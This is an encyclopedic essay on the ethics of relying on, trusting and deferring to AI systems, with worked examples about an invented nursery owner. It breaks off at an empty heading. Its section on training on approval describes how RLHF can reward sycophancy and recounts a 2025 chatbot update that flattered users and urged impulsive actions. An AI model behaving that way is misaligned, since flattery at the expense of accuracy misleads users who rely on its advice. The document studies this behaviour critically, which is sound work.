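# Ethical boundaries in relations between people and AI: companionship, delegation and machine authority

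## Tools, companions and advisers: the basic ideas

The ethics of relations between people and AI concerns when it is reasonable to depend on a machine that talks, when doing so harms or wrongs somebody, and what limits designers and lawmakers should set. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers work on these questions. Discussions usually start with ELIZA, a program the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s.

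### ELIZA

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a conversational program in enough detail for a reader to copy it. A person typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to the computer. The program read the sentence from left to right and looked up each word in a short dictionary of keywords. Each keyword came with templates for splitting a sentence into pieces and rules for reassembling the pieces as a reply. Given "I am very unhappy these days", the program could match "I am" and attach the rest to a stock opening to produce "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" It did not use the meaning of "very unhappy" and would have returned any other words in that place the same way. It split "It seems that you hate me" into four pieces, dropped the first, swapped the pronouns and printed "What makes you think I hate you".

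A few refinements made the replies less mechanical. Keywords had ranks. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranked "I", so the program replied "Who in particular are you thinking of". When a sentence contained no keyword, the program printed a filler such as "Please go on" or retrieved something the user had typed earlier after the word "my". The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords.

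*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), a history of the program, argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, not to invent a chatbot. The script that made ELIZA famous, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly repeats the patient's words back. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can plausibly act as if they know nothing. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the speaker and sustains their sense of being understood, whether or not it is true.

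Weizenbaum also expected a program to lose its magic once someone explained its workings in plain language, an idea that opens his 1966 paper. His secretary's behaviour is hard to reconcile with this. She had watched him work on the program for a long time and, according to Weizenbaum (1967) in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, knew that she was talking to a machine. Yet after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. By 1976 he was writing of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

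The story of Weizenbaum's secretary, who asked for privacy while using ELIZA, is weak evidence that people were deluded about the program. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) compares the surviving versions of the story but fails to identify her. Later writers often confuse her with the "young lady" of the published sample dialogue, which Weizenbaum seems to have tidied up before publication. A request for privacy also doesn't prove a delusion, since people want privacy when they write in a diary without believing that the diary understands them. The story does support the narrower claim that a person can know what the machine is and still want to confide in it.

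This tendency is now called the ELIZA effect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined it in 1995 as people's readiness to read far more understanding than is warranted into words strung together by a computer. The label covers two states of mind. *Ethics at the frontier of human-AI relationships*, a philosophical overview, distinguishes people who sincerely believe that a system has thoughts and feelings from people who talk as if it did, as they might about a character in a novel. Weizenbaum met both kinds. Some of his subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, while his secretary already knew it was not. Many users of today's companion apps fall somewhere in between. One user of Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner, knew that their companion was an AI but still said he was real to them.

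ELIZA's users supplied most of the illusion themselves, but current systems produce text that contributes more to it than ELIZA's did. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that ChatGPT seems designed to encourage the ELIZA effect, because the plain meaning of some of its sentences leads users to misunderstand how it works and what it can do.

### Four things people do with AI systems

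Teresa, an invented example, runs a plant nursery. In the morning she photographs a stack of delivery notes, relies on a chatbot to add them up, and pays the total. At lunch she asks it whether a painkiller is safe with her blood-pressure tablets. The answer is yes, and she defers to it, taking the pill even though she can't judge the pharmacology herself. In the afternoon she delegates a task to an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps), telling it to order spring seedlings from the cheapest supplier, up to a fixed sum. At night she uses the chatbot for company, telling it about a quarrel with her sister without wanting any particular answer.

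Reliance, trust and deference are different. Reliance means acting on the expectation that something will work as it should, without assuming that it cares. Trust is reliance that also expects goodwill or commitment, so failure can count as betrayal. Teresa would be annoyed by a wrong total from the chatbot, as she would by a faulty scale, but she might be hurt if the same error came from a bookkeeper of twenty years who had quietly stopped checking. Deference means believing or doing something because a source says so, without judging the reasons oneself.

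Reliance is calibrated when a person accepts a system's output where it is likely to be right and rejects it where it is likely to be wrong. Teresa's reliance is well calibrated if she lets the chatbot add printed figures but checks the ones in her driver's handwriting. Deskilling is the loss of an ability because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. Teresa would be deskilled if, after five years of using the chatbot this way, she could no longer notice a total that is ten times too large.

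Deference involves authority, a word with two senses. An epistemic authority is a source so much better placed than oneself on some subject that its claims carry special weight in deciding what to believe, as a pharmacist's do for Teresa. A practical authority, such as a court, has the standing to give directives that people have a duty to follow. Knowing about pills does not give the pharmacist any right to order Teresa to take one. Now suppose that Teresa half remembers a warning on the packet. She could weigh the memory against the chatbot's answer, treating the answer as one more piece of evidence. If she instead drops the memory because the chatbot has answered, this is preemption, which means letting an authority's verdict replace one's own reasons rather than adding it to them.

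Delegation means having someone or something else carry out a task or make a decision on your behalf. When Teresa's agent orders seedlings, they arrive in her name and she owes the money. But suppose the agent orders ten times too many, which neither she nor its makers could have foreseen, and a small supplier clears its greenhouses needlessly. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when nobody seems fairly to blame for a harm. One proposed remedy is meaningful human control, a link between people and a system that is strong enough for the system's acts to follow human reasons and for others to trace those acts to a responsible person.

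An AI companion is a conversational system that somebody uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its makers built it for that. *Ethics at the frontier of human-AI relationships* suggests four features that make it useful to speak of a relationship: the exchanges continue over time, they change as they go on, they fit the particular user, and the user attributes states of mind to the system. Teresa's use of a chatbot for sums hardly counts as a relationship, but her evening talks with it may become one, especially if it keeps a record of what she has told it about her sister.

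The same overview sorts relationships with AI into professional, therapeutic, caring, friendly and romantic ones. It also mentions a scheme by Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan in which a system serves as advisor, role model, partner or delegate. Sorting by what the person is doing has the advantage of showing how easily people slide from one activity into another. If Teresa ends the evening by asking whether she should apologise, and does whatever the chatbot suggests, she has gone from seeking company to deferring to the chatbot on a moral question, perhaps without noticing.

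### Training on approval

The chatbot's suggestions depend in part on how its developers trained it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. Developers start with a model that has learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's list of what it tries to reward includes correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers.

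In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score is based on human preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second program that predicts which answers raters will prefer. In a common version, the predicted chance that raters prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ is $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$, where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

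Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, can get in at the rating stage. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest two routes. A rater may prefer the answer that feels more supportive, or may share the user's mistake. Either way the reward model can come to score agreement above correction, and training then magnifies the difference. In the idealised case that they analyse, the trained model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with a probability proportional to

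$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability before this stage of training and $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes towards reward. Some invented numbers show the effect. Say that a model endorses a certain false belief 30% of the time, and that every agreeing answer scores half a point more than every correction. With $\beta = 1$ the rate of agreement rises to about 41%, and with $\beta = 3$ to about 66%. The raters' taste for agreement is the same in both cases; only the pressure has changed. A model that never endorsed the error in the first place would stay at zero.

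Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions in which the user voices a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. So training on approval produces flattery only in some cases, and on most of these questions it favoured the truth. But these questions had known answers, and Teresa's quarrel with her sister does not. A rater who hears only Teresa's side would probably be less willing to reward a reply that takes her sister's, though the experiment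 did not test this.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It later concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Trials with a small number of users had gone well because those users liked the model, though users' approval is a poor test for flattery. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the trials and had to withdraw the update within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

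### How many people use AI for advice and company

OpenAI also admitted that it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, although people were seeking it from ChatGPT much more than they had a year earlier. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% use them daily. One in five adults gets medical advice from chatbots, one in ten turns to them for emotional support or advice, and 4% use them for companionship. Pew's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) puts chatbot use at 66% among adults under 30 and 23% among those aged 65 and over.

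Other surveys have produced much higher figures for personal uses. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, and a third of that group regard their chatbot as a friend. Those who do make up about 9% of online adults, more than double Pew's 4%.

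The two results are closer than they look, because Pew asked about use "for companionship" and the Elon category is wider. iDNES.cz's *Přibývá lidí, kteří sdílejí s umělou inteligencí osobní informace*, a Czech news report on the survey, describes the category as including entertainment and relationship advice as well as romantic talk and contact when lonely. Nearly four in ten people in that group said they sometimes talk to AI to feel less lonely. Someone like Teresa, who opened the chatbot to add up delivery notes and would not say she uses it for companionship, could easily count in the Elon figure but not in Pew's. This is a reason to define AI companions by use. Only 3% of adults in Pew's survey use Character.ai, a service for chatting with artificial characters, while 44% use ChatGPT.

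The reported numbers are even higher for teenagers. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Chatbots Have Moved Quickly from Novelty to Daily Emotional Support* (2026) quotes an official of Common Sense Media, an American group concerned with children and media, who said that more than 70% of teens use chatbots for companionship and about half do so regularly. Such a large gap between teenagers and adults is probably due in part to what the surveyors counted as companionship.

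In Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026), 39% of adults think chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% think they do more to help. Adults under 30 are more negative, with 49% saying chatbots mostly hurt and 23% saying they mostly help, even though this group is more likely than older adults to use chatbots for emotional support. These are opinions about other people, and measuring the effects takes experiments and long-term studies.

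### Three questions for any proposed limit

People who worry about these uses of AI propose limits, such as requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine or forbidding it to give medical advice. Three questions help in judging these limits.

A proposed limit should prevent a harm or a wrong. A harm leaves someone worse off, while a wrong violates a claim they have and can do so without harming them. If a company let Teresa believe that a person was reading her messages, it would wrong her even if her evenings improved. A proposal that rests only on unease gives her no reason to change what she does.

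Does the limit cover the cases where that wrong or harm occurs, and leave the rest alone? Disclosing that a chatbot is a machine only corrects a false belief, so it would not have changed anything for Weizenbaum's secretary, who already knew she was using a program, and it doesn't for Teresa. If the worry is that Teresa talks to the chatbot instead of ringing her sister, a different rule is needed. A ban on medical answers is too broad. It would prevent a wrong answer about the painkiller, but also every right one, including those that reach people who have no pharmacist to ask.

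Some limits on AI become harder to justify as machines become more capable. The case for banning medical answers rests largely on the risk of mistakes, so it weakens as mistakes become rarer, and it would be hard to defend once a chatbot made fewer of them than pharmacists do. The case against deceiving users, however, becomes more pressing as machines imitate people more convincingly. Weizenbaum came to believe that people should keep some kinds of thinking for themselves, and anyone who defends a limit of that sort needs reasons that would still apply if the machine made no mistakes.

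## Whether a machine can be trusted, and how far to rely on it

### Trust as reliance on goodwill

Philosophers who deny that anyone can trust a machine usually start from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier argued that trusting people, unlike merely relying on them, means relying on their goodwill. If someone has poisoned food at the local shop, customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, and may count on new security guards to scare poisoners off. They are then relying on other people's fear rather than trusting them. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. On this account, trusting someone means accepting that they could harm you but not expecting that they will.

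Baier also described trust as handing something over. A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B has some discretion in looking after it. That discretion has limits, so a babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has overstepped, even if he meant well. Discretion partly explains why goodwill matters so much. Parents can't list in advance everything a babysitter should do, so they count on him to care about the child when something unforeseen happens.

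Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, used this distinction to criticise a European Commission expert group, which had proposed that people should trust AI technology itself as well as its developers. He compares three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trust is a prediction that someone will do as expected. The affective account adds goodwill, and the normative account adds that the trusted party ought to act in a certain way and is to blame for failing to. Ryan grants that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and make themselves vulnerable to it, which is all the rational account requires. But he thinks this account describes only reliance. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff properly only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his conduct, but he could not betray them, since they never trusted him. AI has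 no feelings about the people who rely on it and can't be held responsible for what it does, so Ryan would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) cites Freiman for the blunter claim that trust in an artefact is a category mistake.

The argument needs two premises, that trust expects goodwill and that machines have none. Katherine Hawley rejected the first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains her view with the example of a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch to work. You may come to rely on the leftovers, but the colleague never committed to feeding you, so you would be wrong to feel betrayed if one day there were none. In Hawley's view, a commitment turns reliance into trust, whatever the motive behind it.

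A chatbot can print "I'll keep that in mind", which looks like a commitment, but a commitment needs somebody who understands it and can be held to it. Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026) make a similar point in *Beyond the algorithm* about the Confucian virtue of *xìn*, which concerns keeping one's word with moral judgement. A language model might mimic keeping its word without exercising that judgement.

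Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, depart further from Baier. They take trustworthiness to be a disposition to meet one's obligations, and they argue that anything with a function has something close enough to obligations. A heart should pump blood and a satnav should find an accurate route. On their account, an AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to fulfil its function in the way its designers intended. This fits ordinary speech, since people say they trust a well-maintained car. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, likewise holds that people do trust inanimate things, though his title suggests they shouldn't.

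Carter and Nyrup object that if the function of YouTube's recommender system is to keep people watching, it could spread conspiracy theories, fulfil that function perfectly and still count as fully trustworthy. Kelp and Simion reply that it would be trustworthy at keeping people watching, but not at preventing conspiracy theories. Their reply is consistent, but it gives up what most users want "trustworthy" to mean. When Teresa, the nursery owner, tells a chatbot about the quarrel with her sister, she wants to know whether it will serve her. A companion app that holds her attention until midnight, exactly as its maker wants, may not serve her. Fulfilling a function may serve anybody, so it differs from goodwill in Baier's sense, which is directed at the person who trusts.

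The second premise, which looks safer, is a claim about existing machines. Ryan confined his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and a general-purpose chatbot no longer fits that description. The argument now depends on his claim that AI can't feel or care. Ryan draws on Karen Jones's account of goodwill, and she wrote that only agents, "natural or artificial", can be trusted. If a later system did care about its users, the goodwill account would not rule out trusting it. "Category mistake" is therefore too strong, because improving the systems could not correct a category mistake. People who expect goodwill from present systems are probably just mistaken about what those systems are like.

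### Trusting the company

Ryan suggests trusting the people behind the machine. He says eBay users rely on the website to work and trust the company to deal with fraud. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, discussed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026). The airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information.

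Hawley doubted that groups can be trusted at all, because she thought there was no difference between trusting a group and relying on it. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, accepts that Hawley's doubt puts the burden of proof on those who believe in group trust, and tries to meet it with an account based on commitments. Song and colleagues treat trust as spread across a network of technology, developers, professional users and legal institutions, each of which has to meet a minimum standard. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some group unjustly even when everyone in it means well.

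A company is still a better candidate for trust than its chatbot, since it can make promises and others can hold it to them. Its motives are probably mixed, like those of Baier's shopkeeper, whose customers trust him to want them unharmed at least as long as this doesn't cut into his profits. But trusting the company would do little to help Teresa decide whether to accept a particular answer. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update of April 2025 within days, which is some evidence of good faith, but the withdrawal didn't improve the advice people had already taken from that model.

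### When checking helps

A user may accept or reject a machine's advice, and the advice may be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. Calibrated reliance can fail because the user rejects too much right advice or accepts too much wrong advice. For example, a user may accept nearly all the right advice but also most of the wrong advice.

Suppose an AI system reads 100 delivery notes for Teresa and gets 80 right. She checks them all and fixes 10 of the 20 errors, but she also changes 10 correct readings to wrong ones.

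| | Teresa accepts | Teresa overrules |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80) | 70 stay right | 10 become wrong |
| AI wrong (20) | 10 stay wrong | 10 become right |

She ends with 80 right readings, as many as if she had gone for a walk. Checking improves the total only when repairs outnumber mistaken overrides. If the system is right with probability $p$, and the user repairs a share $c$ of its errors and spoils a share $o$ of its right answers, the final accuracy is

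$$p(1-o) + (1-p)\,c,$$

which exceeds $p$ only if $c/o > p/(1-p)$. At 80% accuracy, Teresa has to be more than four times as likely to overrule a wrong reading as a right one. At 95% the figure is nineteen. So the better the system becomes, the more discerning its checker has to be, a difficulty for any law that puts a person in charge of checking. The formula counts all errors as equally bad, though, and Teresa might sensibly accept several spoiled totals to catch one dangerous answer about her tablets.

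In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources and let them revise. Over 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 errors but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

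That is a clear gain over working alone. But the published counts also imply that the model was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so the physicians with the model did worse than the model by itself. They reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the model was wrong, and a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right. They were about three times as likely to depart from wrong advice as from right advice, but they needed to be seven times as likely to match the model working alone.

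### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers described it first in aviation and later in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion* reviews an older study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which encouraged the radiologists to believe the rest.

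Training doesn't seem to remove the bias. In a trial reported in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had all received 20 hours of AI training worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. The researchers had deliberately put clinically significant errors in the suggestions shown to one group. About 70% of participants consulted the model, and the group with the flawed advice reasoned significantly worse than the other.

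Trials with planted errors show what can happen when advice is wrong, but the harm in practice depends on how often it is wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists switched to the AI's side of a diagnostic threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, 29 times for the better and 38 for the worse. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a loss of accuracy in only 32 of 5,264 observations and more frequent improvements. That model was wrong just 120 times, so there were few bad suggestions to follow.

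An AI that converses with people can also persuade them to accept wrong answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an adviser. In most conditions the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a given answer. Depending on the condition, it was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with a reliably right model 67% of the time and a reliably wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants did not learn to tell the two apart.

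Even with feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of participants in the first experiment, where they felt unsure about the last question. Those who noticed its errors rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations. They could see that the model was unreliable but could not tell incompetence from ill will, a distinction Baier's account asks people to make. The false answers were probably more persuasive than ordinary mistakes, because the researchers had told the model to defend them as well as it could.

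People can also make the opposite mistake and give a program less weight than its accuracy deserves, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Algorithm appreciation means leaning towards the program, sometimes too far. Jones and colleagues trace the first idea to experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015 and the second to work by Logg and colleagues in 2019. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants went along with language models 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. The difference may reflect how well the models argued more than a preference for machines.

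*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, which found that those who overestimated their own competence relied on AI too little. Aversion and automation bias can also coexist in one person. The dermatology counts show that the same physicians ignored a good deal of correct advice and accepted some that was wrong.

### Explanations, confidence signals and pauses

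Having an AI system explain its advice can make people more likely to accept it without making them better at spotting its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overruled wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%). Explanations therefore help if the system is usually right. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues with much the same result, and a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which people did better when they had a source to check or an inconsistency to notice.

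Citations can also lead people to accept a wrong answer. When the physicians in Chanda's study had started out wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer in 76.9% of cases where they judged that a citation supported it and in 34% where they judged that none did. When they had started out right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 92% of cases where they saw no support for the model's answer, but in only 34.8% (8 of 23) where they thought a citation supported it. The numbers are small, and a persuasive answer may have made its citations look better than they were. But the physicians were specialists, and the researchers had asked them to assess each source.

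General warnings have little effect. Blanchard and colleagues review a study in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change whether medical students took its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, and helped people detect errors in three domains. This fits the formula, because a general warning, if it has any effect, makes people less likely to accept right answers as well as wrong ones.

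Signals of how reliable an AI's advice is in a particular case look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians and six cases, three of which came with seriously flawed advice from ChatGPT. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial doesn't show which part of the added information made the difference. The rating came from averaging three different language models, which may matter because a chatbot's own statement that it is sure is weaker evidence than a second opinion. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong.

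A forced pause makes people think before they see the advice, for instance by having them commit to an answer first. There is little evidence that this works with language models. Chanda's physicians and Jones's participants all answered first, and many still gave up correct answers, though neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately. Time alone is not enough either. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists were misled by wrong advice at about the same rate with and without time pressure, although their errors were larger under pressure.

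Quick feedback has the clearest support, and Teresa can arrange some of it herself. If she adds up every twentieth delivery note by hand before looking at the chatbot's total, she will learn fairly soon how far to rely on it for sums. She can't do this with the painkiller, because she might get only one chance to discover a wrong answer, or with the quarrel with her sister, because she will never have a correct answer to check against.

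## Deferring to a machine on matters of fact

Teresa can't safely test the chatbot's answer about the painkiller, so she has to decide how much to trust it. Philosophers have long argued over how much people should trust experts, and some now apply the same arguments to AI.

### What makes a source an authority

Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022) surveys that debate. On his account, an epistemic authority's advantage may lie in true beliefs, knowledge or understanding, but it has to be substantial. A person who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Authority can also lapse. If your doctor, whose advice used to be sound, tells you to take 4,000 pills a day, you should stop treating her as an authority. Jäger prefers to require that the source actually be superior, because if believing it superior were enough, as some philosophers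 think, any successful charlatan would count.

It is less clear whether a system without beliefs can be an authority. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) contrasts Alvin Goldman's view that an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for its judgements with Rico Hauswald's view that it only has to be better placed to provide reliable knowledge. Lange sides with Hauswald, arguing that AI systems already seem to serve as authorities, so definitions that require beliefs must be wrong. This does not rule out Goldman's view, because he could reply that people use these systems as they use a thermometer, relying on it without considering it an expert.

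The philosopher Linda Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, allows that even a GPS device can be authoritative for her. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, objects that a person who tells you something takes on part of the responsibility for your believing it, which no instrument can do. Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, conclude that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where people accept responsibility for them. Taken literally, this seems too strong, because a thermometer whose maker has gone bankrupt still gives you a good reason to believe that the room is cold.

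An output can be good evidence even if nobody answers for it, and deciding what to believe depends on the evidence. A system could be right far more often than Teresa and still lack expertise in the sense used by Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), who deny in *Experts or Authorities?* that AI can have genuine expertise. Bell (2026) suggests a way to avoid the dispute in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*. Present systems probably lack the intention to communicate that most definitions of testimony require, but we can treat a system as if it were a human witness to decide when to rely on it.

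### The track-record argument

Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief should preempt your own reasons on the matter, an idea she adapted from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. On her view, you can still remember those reasons, but you should no longer count them for or against the answer.

The main argument for preemption concerns track records, and an invented case shows how it works. Teresa often has to decide whether a sick plant has something contagious. She is right 75% of the time. An AI system that judges from photographs is right 90% of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently. Over 1,000 plants the results would be:

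| | Teresa right | Teresa wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 675 | 225 |
| AI wrong | 75 | 25 |

If she always follows the system, she is right 900 times. If she instead follows her own opinion in a third of their disagreements, with no special insight into which third to choose, she is right 850 times. That is better than the 750 she gets on her own, but worse than always following the system.

In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Arnon Keren agrees with Zagzebski that preemption is often rational but thinks this argument fails to show it. Keren notes that Raz's original example was a decision whether to sell shares, where you must either sell or not. With beliefs, you can also suspend judgement. If Teresa did so whenever she and the system disagreed, she would hold 25 false beliefs instead of 100, but only 675 true ones, with 300 plants left undecided. Zagzebski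 replies that an authority can suspend judgement too, and that you do best to follow her when she does. She adds that someone who cares more about avoiding error than about gaining truth may reasonably withhold belief more often. But if the authority doesn't know that Teresa disagrees, only Teresa can take the disagreement into account.

Keren also objects that a source can be better than you and still not be good enough to believe. Suppose Al is hopeless on some question, and Sue, a second-year student, is slightly less hopeless. Al isn't justified in believing Sue just because his own guess would be worse. He needs grounds for thinking that she has good reasons for her view. For an AI system, a long record of accurate answers might provide such grounds, even if nobody can state those reasons.

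### Lange's objections and his alternative

Lange uses the term "AI preemptionism" for the extension of Zagzebski's view to machines. He sees its appeal, since some specialised systems don't tire and can improve faster than any human expert. He also cites their freedom from social and economic pressure, though that freedom is doubtful for a commercial chatbot trained partly on users' approval. But he thinks three standard objections to preemption apply more strongly to AI.

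One concern is uncritical deference. A layperson may know a relevant fact that an authority doesn't. But when a system has an impressive record and nobody can see how it reaches its answers, users may assume that it has already considered whatever they know.

Lange also worries about entrenchment. Jennifer Lackey argued that people raised in an irrational community will choose their authorities by its standards, and that preemption then gives them no way to correct their beliefs. AI systems can make this worse by shaping what people see, and Lange says they show no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn a user. Jäger partly answers Lackey by arguing that a cult leader is not in a better position to know and so was never an authority, but he admits that this doesn't help people who have already mistaken one for an authority. Lange's point about warning signs is somewhat dated, because many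 chatbots now display steps of reasoning before they answer. But according to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), these displays can make a system seem superior and encourage people to defer to it.

The remaining objection is that preemption leaves people without their own grounds for belief. A doctor who drops her medical reasoning in favour of an opaque system's diagnosis has no reasons to replace it with, because the system does not explain its diagnosis. If the diagnosis later turns out to be unreliable, she has little other basis for judging the case.

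Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, on which the output of an artificial authority is one reason among others, though a weighty one. In practice the user defers by default, and withholds or reconsiders deference when

- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors;
- a comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees;
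- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

He argues that this slows deskilling by keeping experts engaged, and that it gives people a reason independent of moral or political values to oversee AI.

The disagreement with preemptionists is smaller than it sounds. Thomas Grundmann, who defends preemption, also lets laypeople reject an authority when other authorities disagree, when it makes logical mistakes, or when its claims conflict with other disciplines. The two sides disagree mainly about what users should do with their own evidence on the question itself. Even there, Constantin and Grundmann make an exception. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye and you see nothing in a clear sky, you may trust your eyes, because the question is no longer within the astronomer's domain. Jäger finds this odd, since it would seem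 to follow that the astronomer also loses her authority when you look up and see the comet. A simpler explanation is that you may trust your eyes because they give you good evidence.

### What a disagreement is worth

Teresa's plants show what weighing can add. She and the system disagree about 300 of the 1,000, and the system is right about 225 of those. So when they disagree, the probability that the system is right is

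$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.25}{0.9 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 0.75} = \frac{0.225}{0.225 + 0.075} = 75\%.$$

When they disagree, she should still side with the system, but with less confidence than its 90% record alone would justify. When they agree, it is right in 675 cases out of 700, or about 96%. If she replaced her own opinion with the system's verdict, she would be 90% confident whether or not they agreed. The difference could matter if she has to choose between burning a whole batch and waiting two days for a laboratory test.

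Now suppose she notices that only the plants beside the greenhouse heater look ill, a pattern the photographs don't show. Suppose also that this pattern is five times as likely if the system is wrong and the plants are merely scorched as it is if the system is right. The odds that the system is right then fall from 3:1 to 3:5, a probability of 37.5%, so she should overrule it.

A more accurate system is harder to overrule. If it were right 99% of the time, the odds in a disagreement would start at 33 to one in its favor, and the same clue would still leave it about 87% likely to be right. Teresa would need a much stronger clue, or several people who agreed with her. If three people who are each right 75% of the time and err independently all contradicted the original system, which is right 90% of the time, its chance of being right would fall to 25%.

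The 96% figure depends heavily on the assumption that Teresa and the system make errors independently. If the same spots on a leaf mislead them both, their agreement is less reassuring than that figure implies. Agreement is also worth less if she tells a chatbot what she thinks before asking, because a sycophantic model may just repeat her opinion.

### Whether lay users can do the weighing

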